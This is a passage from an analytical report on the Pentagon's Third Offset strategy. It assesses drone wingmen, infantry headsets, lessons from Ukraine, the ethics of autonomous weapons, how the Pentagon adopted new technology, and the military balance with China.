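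The two competing designs first flew in August and October 2025, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. One of the General Atomics aircraft crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and the design's test flights stopped for about six weeks until engineers had a software fix. The Air Force still ordered both designs into production in June. It wants at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, at no more than about a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that by September the goal was at least 500 by 2032. The Air Force eventually intends to field about 1,000.

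Those are plans. The aircraft have been flying with test crews and with an experimental unit in Nevada, whose work the Congressional Research Service (2025) described as operational assessment. At the start of December 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that a YFQ-42 had fired the air-to-air missile.

The software that will make the drones teammates is less settled than the airframes. The Air Force buys it separately, so that one company's program can run on another's aircraft. Three companies are competing to supply it, and the service will choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if pilots find the software useful, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. This gives pilots unusual power over the companies that make the software.

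### Headsets and ground robots

Work had guaranteed that infantry would soon wear head-up displays. The Army tried to give them the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a set of augmented-reality goggles with sensors and a computer worn on the body. It spent seven years on three versions and built almost 10,000 units of the first two, none of which will reach the field. Soldiers found the headsets hard to wear and no better than the equipment they already had, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

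Version 1.0 of the headset got poor reviews in operational tests, and the Army then built version 1.1 without running such tests. Users were still complaining about weight and poor performance in low light with version 1.2. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $1.8 billion for the whole programme. The Army moved the contract from Microsoft to Anduril in 2025 and is using 400 of the latest headsets to design a replacement. Work's model for a display that helps a person think was the F-35 helmet, but a pilot wears that helmet strapped into a seat, while an infantryman has to run in the dark wearing his headset.

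Ground robots have advanced less than drones, as Work expected when he called them the hardest problem. He wanted robots at the front of every breach by December 2025. In May 2026 Michael cited demonstrations in which DARPA's autonomous vehicles worked alongside Army units on dangerous tasks, but these fall some way short of Work's goal. Grant, who admires Work, says the US military, "especially the Army", has been slow to embrace autonomy.

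### What Ukraine showed

Grant believes the war in Ukraine has largely vindicated Work. Some Ukrainian units have stopped sending people on resupply runs and use ground robots instead, because the area behind the front has become too deadly. He gives an estimate that drones and the mines they drop account for 90% of destroyed vehicles.

The clearest advance in autonomy is terminal guidance, which takes over the last stretch of a drone's flight. The pilot flies by camera until a target appears, then taps it on the screen. Software on the drone tracks the target and steers the drone into it. The attack can continue even if jamming near the target cuts the radio link. Crews collect footage every day and use it to retrain their models at night. This is a working version of the learning network Work wanted, although it updates daily and his missile example assumed updates within minutes.

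Work was Grant's boss, so Grant is not a neutral judge, and his evidence supports some of Work's ideas better than others. Robots save lives by carrying ammunition, but they are not leading assaults. The war has also favoured the defender, while Work's problem was how American forces could break into a region that an enemy already held. Grant now doubts that an attacker can mass forces for a breakthrough like the German ones Work admired, because drones find and hit any concentration of forces within minutes.

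Work foresaw this difficulty. In 2015 he recalled that the Army had reorganised in 1956 so that it could disperse under the threat of atomic attack and regroup to fight. It gave up after five years because the technology was not good enough. He said guided weapons posed the same problem, and he had no solution yet.

### The cost of a shot

Cheap drones also strengthen Work's old complaint about the cost of missile defence. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that spending a multi-million-dollar missile on a $20,000 drone is "a losing equation". A $2 million missile, for example, costs 100 times as much as the drone. One such shot can still make sense if it saves a radar or a barracks full of people, but the attacker can keep sending drones until the defender runs out of missiles. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each.

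According to Grant, Work thought hypersonic missiles were impressive but too expensive to buy in useful numbers, and argued that only low-cost autonomous systems could deliver precision on a large scale. The Army's hypersonic programme supports his view on price and quantity. Its first battery has four launchers and eight missiles, and GAO found it more than two years late. But the drones in the second Gauntlet were tested at 15 kilometres, and even low-cost weapons with enough range for the Pacific, Work's hardest problem, will cost more than those drones.

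The Pentagon is counting on lasers and high-power microwaves for defence. They use electricity instead of missiles, so each shot costs little. Michael told Congress that the department was close to fielding them at scale. At the industry event the same month, he listed problems engineers still had to fix, including cost, size, durability and range. Work once had similar hopes for the railgun.

### Who decides to kill

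Work's rule was that only people decide to kill, but he made an exception for defence against attacks too fast for people to handle. In November 2015 he applied this exception to cyber and electronic attacks and attacks on satellites, as well as to missiles.

His own example of the drone wingmen did not fit the rule easily. Under one of Kaminski's six settings, a drone would scan a sector and fire if an aircraft did not return a friendly identification signal. The pilot who chose that setting would have authorised attacks on a category of aircraft rather than a particular target, and an aircraft that failed to answer could be an airliner or an ally with a broken transponder. Ukrainian terminal guidance fits the rule more easily, since the pilot picks the particular vehicle before the software takes over. But a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks into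 view.

By 2021 Work was putting more weight on responsibility for a weapon's use than on each decision to fire. His April 2021 CNAS paper, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, held that the laws of war apply to these weapons as to any others and that people in a responsible chain of command must answer for them. Work was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. At a commission meeting in January 2021, he argued that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers and that the country had a moral duty at least to explore the possibility.

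Opponents doubted that responsibility could work this way. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It was concerned that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. A commander can accept formal responsibility for an attack they could not have foreseen, and a court may then find nobody to blame. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the commission's emphasis on keeping up with China and Russia would encourage an arms race.

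Work's argument partly answers the first objection, because soldiers also kill the wrong people, and a weapon that did so less often would save lives. But nobody has yet compared such weapons with soldiers in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to fool the sensors. That comparison requires rigorous independent testing, and the Pentagon has been cutting the office that does it.

US policy has never required a person to approve every shot. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and before fielding. It exempts some systems that defend bases and vehicles under human supervision, much as Work's rule did.

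Michael considers the debate "a little ideological". In May 2026 he said human oversight of the final decision was essential in some situations and an obstacle in others, such as mine-sweeping, intercepting missiles from space and using lasers against drone swarms. Those tasks are all defensive, and Work would probably have accepted doing them without that oversight. Offensive swarms are harder to fit within his rule. Stanley's office is developing semi-autonomous ones under the Swarm Forge project, and Work wanted a single commander to direct a whole swarm. One person can choose a swarm's mission and search area, but could not examine every target if dozens of drones attacked at once.

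## Pentagon adoption, competition with China and Work's later judgements

Work could not field any of these systems himself, because the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps choose most of what they buy and decide how to fight with it. The Third Offset therefore depended on persuading them. Before he took office, Work consulted William Perry and other veterans of the second offset. Grant told Gentile and colleagues that Work learned from that effort that senior leaders had to drive a change this large but start small. Perry could not simply order the Air Force to set aside its other priorities for guided weapons, so he improved the technology step by step until the services were persuaded.

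### The panel and the Breakfast Club

In autumn 2014 Work created the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel. Its 15 to 20 senior members, drawn from the services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies, met every three months, usually in the Secretary of Defense's conference room. A working group of colonels and civilians of similar rank, known as the Breakfast Club, met twice a month at 8:30 in the morning to prepare the panel's work.

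Grant, who directed the panel, told Manea that the Pentagon was full of good ideas that had stalled because no senior leader backed them. The panel looked for such ideas, including Project Maven, and brought them to Work, who could find money for them. It also oversaw the satellite operations centre and a programme that used machine learning on satellite images to help counter North Korean missiles.

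Work hoped that war games would change minds where briefings had failed, because officers could see for themselves how a new weapon changed a battle plan. The services had been keeping the results of their games to themselves. Work and General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, moved some of the services' war-gaming money into a central fund, and anyone who wanted a grant from it had to put the preliminary findings in a shared archive.

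Work's office wanted the Army to take up land-based anti-ship missiles, so his staff slipped a line about the Army's coastal artillery in the 1800s into a speech by Hagel. Grant says this gave cover to the Army officers who already liked the idea.

### What the services stood to lose

Many officials thought they had heard the same ideas before, under names such as "Transformation" and the "Revolution in Military Affairs". Kathryn Harris, Hagel's special assistant, said many leaders "figured they could just wait this out". Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, estimated that a third of the Breakfast Club believed in the Third Offset at first, a third came because they had orders to, and the rest were curious sceptics.

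The services also feared that spending on new technology would eventually leave them with fewer brigades, aircraft squadrons and ships. Work thought they cared too much about size. Grant is harsher, and says the Navy and Air Force clung to the idea of fighting their way through China's missile defences because it justified the ships and fighters they loved.

Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who had worked on the Third Offset for the Navy, told Gentile and colleagues that the Navy accepted the need for modern weapons but had to operate its existing fleet and pay for programmes already under way. He said it had little room for anything else unless it could "stop doing something". This objection is serious because Work was asking the services to give up forces they might need the following year for machines that, by his own estimate, could take decades to mature, and he would not be in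 office long enough to guarantee that they arrived.

The sums he moved were small by Pentagon standards. In a June 2018 interview, published as Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages* (2018), he said that about $20 billion of a $3 trillion defence programme, or about 0.7%, had gone into advanced capabilities in 2016 and 2017. He mentioned hypersonic weapons among the investments of the time, so the share for AI was probably smaller. When asked whether the $20 billion was enough, he said he didn't think so.

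Carter had set up the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012 to find new uses for existing weapons. Its budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. The office's best-known success was adapting the SM-6, an air-defence missile, so that it could also sink ships.

### The Defense Innovation Unit

Carter proposed an outpost in Silicon Valley in April 2015, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened in Mountain View. Its model was In-Q-Tel, the venture fund the CIA created in 1999. In-Q-Tel takes a stake in the companies it backs, which puts some founders off, so the new unit offered contracts instead. The unit started badly, and in May 2016 Carter replaced its director with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity firm.

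Shah refused to start a project unless a military customer would help pay for it. If the customer could not find a couple of million dollars, he reasoned, the need was not a real priority. He said it took 60 days on average to get from a request for proposals to a contract. In one project, Navy SEALs wanted protection for the first person to enter a building on a raid, who was often wounded or killed. They had hoped for robotic body armour, which proved impractical. Shah's unit sent them to five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a small drone that could fly into a room, map it and locate the people inside. The drone was a modest version of the robot that Work wanted to go first through every breach. The contract was worth $1.5 million.

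Shah thought the drone mattered less than the proof that the Pentagon could buy things this way. By early 2024 the unit had produced more than 80 prototypes, and 52 had led to products in military use. That rate of nearly two in three overstates the unit's success, because a product counted however few the forces bought. In *DIU 3.0*, Beck (2024), the unit's director at the time, admitted that the forces had "rarely adopted" its products on a scale large enough to affect the most important war plans. He wanted to concentrate on the worst gaps and work more closely with the services, which have the money to buy in bulk. The first test of this approach was Replicator, which fell well short of its target.

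### After July 2017

The panel ended not long after Work left. Jim Mattis, the new Secretary of Defense, told Selva that the Third Offset was a method of getting new capabilities, not a strategy. Patrick Shanahan, the former Boeing executive who took Work's post, chaired the panel only once, according to Harris. It last met in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club ended at the same time. Work later said that a duller name might have provoked less resistance.

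Gentile and colleagues think it is too early to say whether the effort offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, but they judge that it succeeded in influencing the 2018 National Defense Strategy and in bringing the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley.

The case for the first success is good. In 2014 the White House still avoided describing China as a potential adversary. The 2018 strategy named competition between states as the country's main security concern, replacing terrorism, and listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that mattered most. Work regards the strategy as essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon strategy official under Mattis, said the department "could not have had" the document without Work's effort. But several other leaders were moving the same way by 2014, and Russia's seizure of Crimea that year strengthened their argument. Gentile and colleagues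 accept that the shift might have happened anyway.

The claim about Silicon Valley is weaker. Their own history describes Google's withdrawal from Maven as a blow to the Pentagon's plan to rely on such companies. The DIU had given small firms a way to sell to the military, but it had not secured the cooperation of the large ones.

Both verdicts also rely heavily on participants' memories, because most of the documents were on hard drives and servers that the historians could not easily reach. One participant, Christine Wormuth, had attended the panel and was also the RAND programme director who provided resources and guidance for the research. The historians warn about the limits of memory and invite scepticism. The account is probably reliable on who met and what they did, but less so on how much difference this made.

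### "Maybe I was wrong"

In June 2018, less than a year after leaving office, Work asked at a CNAS conference whether China was offsetting the United States. In an interview there, he told Defense & Aerospace Report that "maybe I was wrong" to talk about a third offset, because the phrase suggested that America was ahead and had time to plan.

Work thought he could see a coherent Chinese strategy, though China did not call it an offset. In his account, China used industrial espionage to develop weapons faster. In a war, its forces would try to break the American battle network, an approach known in Chinese doctrine as "system-destruction warfare", and would strike first with large salvos of missiles that outranged American ones. China also aimed to use AI to get ahead of the United States, and would keep some weapons secret until the first day of fighting.

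To show what such salvos could do, he cited the battle of Okinawa in 1945, where Japan sent 2,800 kamikaze aircraft against the American fleet. He called them the first guided missiles of the Pacific. Only 14% got through what was then the best naval defence in the world, but they sank 34 ships and damaged 368. He said Chinese missiles would be much more formidable.

Work still did not think the United States was behind "yet", and he said several times that it had not lost the race. But his standard for success had fallen. In 2015 he could accept a world of fast followers as long as America was the fast leader. Now he wanted to make sure the country was "at least a real fast follower" in AI, even if it did not "lead substantially".

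Work kept his central hypothesis that a battle network with enough machine learning and autonomy could go on fighting after an enemy had damaged it. He called this "pretty sound" and proposed testing it by including in every exercise a specialist opposing force that would try to jam and hack the network. If American units could fight through the attack, China would have less reason to expect a quick victory; otherwise, the Pentagon would have to find "a different way to do business".

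The interviewer, Vago Muradian, joked that Work was to blame for China's national AI plan because he had spent years telling the world how important AI would be. Work laughed, but the point is fair. He had always held that a country should reveal some capabilities to deter its rivals and conceal others for use in war, and speeches meant to impress Beijing could also have helped it decide where to invest.

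### The 2025 deadline

Work also called for a national commission on AI. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) that summer, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as chair. Its 756-page final report came out in March 2021, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).

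The tone was darker than in 2018. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China an AI peer in many areas and the leader in some applications, and said the Pentagon must be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defined this as troops having basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout their training, exercises and operations.

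*Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025), published that September by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is the fullest check on these targets. SCSP has a stake in the findings. Schmidt chairs it, Bajraktari runs it and Work sits on its board of advisers. It also exists to press for reform, which gives it a reason to conclude that reform is unfinished.

| NSCAI target | Due | Later evidence | Result |
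|---|---|---|---|
| Define the architecture of a joint warfighting network | End of 2021 | In 2025 Lyons and colleagues reported that the joint network still lacked a central framework to guide and measure the services' spending | Probably missed |
| Set performance goals for AI and digital readiness | End of 2021 | No clear public evidence | Unclear |
| Give troops basic digital literacy | 2025 | Lyons and colleagues found too few digitally skilled people among those who buy the software, but did not measure troops | Unclear |
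| Use AI throughout training, exercises and operations | 2025 | Lyons and colleagues found advanced uses "largely confined to isolated units" | Missed |
| Spend $8 billion a year on Pentagon AI research, up from about $1.5 billion | 2025 | The Pentagon's fiscal 2024 request put AI spending at about $1.8 billion | Very probably missed |

The Pentagon was also slow to buy software. It introduced a faster purchasing route in 2020, but only 82 programmes had used it by March 2025. Members of both parties were impatient. At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing, published as *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations*, chairman Mike Gallagher said he did not think any member believed the department was moving fast enough.

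Maven spread to every combatant command in 2026, soon after the deadline. The force's use of AI is no longer limited to "isolated units", though having an account on a system does not make a unit good at using AI. The Pentagon seems to be meeting the commission's target for widespread use late rather than abandoning it.

AI development has also sped up. Early in 2025 SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* described the Pentagon as a "distant observer" of the race for advanced AI. The department has since signed up most of the leading companies for its classified networks. But according to Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026), the leading laboratories released about eighteen frontier models in eight months. At that rate, if a military needs two years to approve a model, the laboratories will have released about fifty newer ones by the time it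 can use it.

### Six consecutive miracles

By April 2024 Work was focusing on why good prototypes failed to spread. Work, Brown and Lord (2024) argued in *Innovation Adoption for All*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, that the Pentagon was good at inventing things but bad at moving them from test ranges to the field. They said a project needed a clear problem, a capable team with real authority, a military customer who would own the result, a suitable contract, steady funding and the support of a senior leader. Few projects had all six, and they complained that success took "six consecutive miracles". They thought the Pentagon could supply all six without new legal powers, though it needed more flexible budgets.

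Prototypes lack a customer more often than they lack anything else. A team can build a good drone with innovation funding, but someone in the Army or Navy then has to train people to use it, maintain it and argue for its funding in the next budget. If nobody has agreed to do this at the start, the drone doesn't get past the demonstration stage.

This was a change in Work's approach. In office he had relied on a special panel, a working group and small teams such as Maven's. Now he and his co-authors wrote that special organisations "lack the scale to drive innovation across the entire department", and that ordinary programme offices had to learn to work the same way. They still gave senior leaders the central role, which carries a risk, since Work's own panel stopped meeting when a deputy secretary with other interests took over.

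The authors had commercial ties to the industry they discussed. Michael Brown, who ran the DIU from 2018 to 2022, is a partner at the investment firm Shield Capital. Ellen Lord, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, sits on company boards. Work joined the board of the missile maker Raytheon in August 2017, weeks after leaving office. Investors in new defence firms would gain from the changes the article recommends, while an established contractor such as Raytheon might lose orders to those firms. Beck, a serving official, had reached much the same diagnosis two months earlier.

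### The balance with China

In July 2024 the Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024), a panel that Congress had set up to review defence policy, concluded that China had largely negated the American military advantage in the western Pacific. In January 2015 Work had forecast nearly the opposite, that the advantage would end up firmly with the United States and its allies. His prediction was for "the coming decades", so it has not yet failed, but after about ten years the trend favoured China.

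The commission's judgement applies to one region. Grant points out that the United States is still the only country able to keep up a bombing campaign anywhere in the world, thanks to its long-range bombers and hundreds of tanker aircraft. But most of its other aircraft need airfields or carriers near the fight, and Chinese missiles threaten both. If those missiles pushed American forces back to Australia, the bombers would be almost the only aircraft still able to reach the fight.

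China's military adoption of AI is harder to assess. Lyons and colleagues cite Beijing's goal of building "intelligentization", its term for the use of AI throughout the armed forces, into its military by 2027. But American experience since 2021 shows that a military's actual use of AI can fall far short of its plans. Lyons and colleagues also describe a scenario, which they label hypothetical, in which the United States loses a war over Taiwan in 2027, partly because of swarms of Chinese drones. This shows what American planners fear but is not evidence of Chinese units' abilities. China has fought no recent war that would show whether its software works against an enemy trying to disrupt it.

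The American campaign against Iran showed that AI can help a force choose and strike thousands of targets, but it does not settle whether Work's hypothesis was right, because that concerned a network under heavy attack. Iran hit data centres in the Gulf, yet American forces went on striking hundreds of targets a day. China would try to blind satellites, jam data links and destroy airfields in the first hours, and it has far more missiles than Iran and the industry to replace them. The Gulf War of 1991 similarly left doubt about whether the second offset would have worked against a stronger opponent.

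Critics say the Third Offset was another of the Pentagon's periodic enthusiasms for technology. Gentile and colleagues concede that it may have achieved little more than the fashions of the 1990s did, if judged narrowly by counting only weapons that offset Chinese and Russian strength. Others complained that it was never a real military strategy. Grant replies that it was meant as a plan for a long technical competition, not as a military strategy, and that a country that will be outnumbered needs some other advantage.

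In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025), Bajraktari defends the choice of technologies, saying that AI, autonomy and human–machine teaming are still the defining technologies of the era and that the task now is "operationalising and scaling" them at speed. Ukraine and Maven support his view of the technologies, but this is only a partial defence of the Third Offset. Work had said that being first with a technology doesn't matter unless a force can use it effectively, so by Work's standard a failure to scale was a failure of the strategy.

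Bajraktari also sees the Third Offset taking shape in "Hellscape", an American concept for filling the Taiwan Strait with cheap autonomous weapons if China invades. The Chinese fleet would have to break through them, and the United States would have the advantage that drones have given defenders in Ukraine. The concept would require enormous numbers of drones, though offset strategies were supposed to spare the United States from matching its rivals' numbers. China was already one of the world's leading drone makers in 2018.
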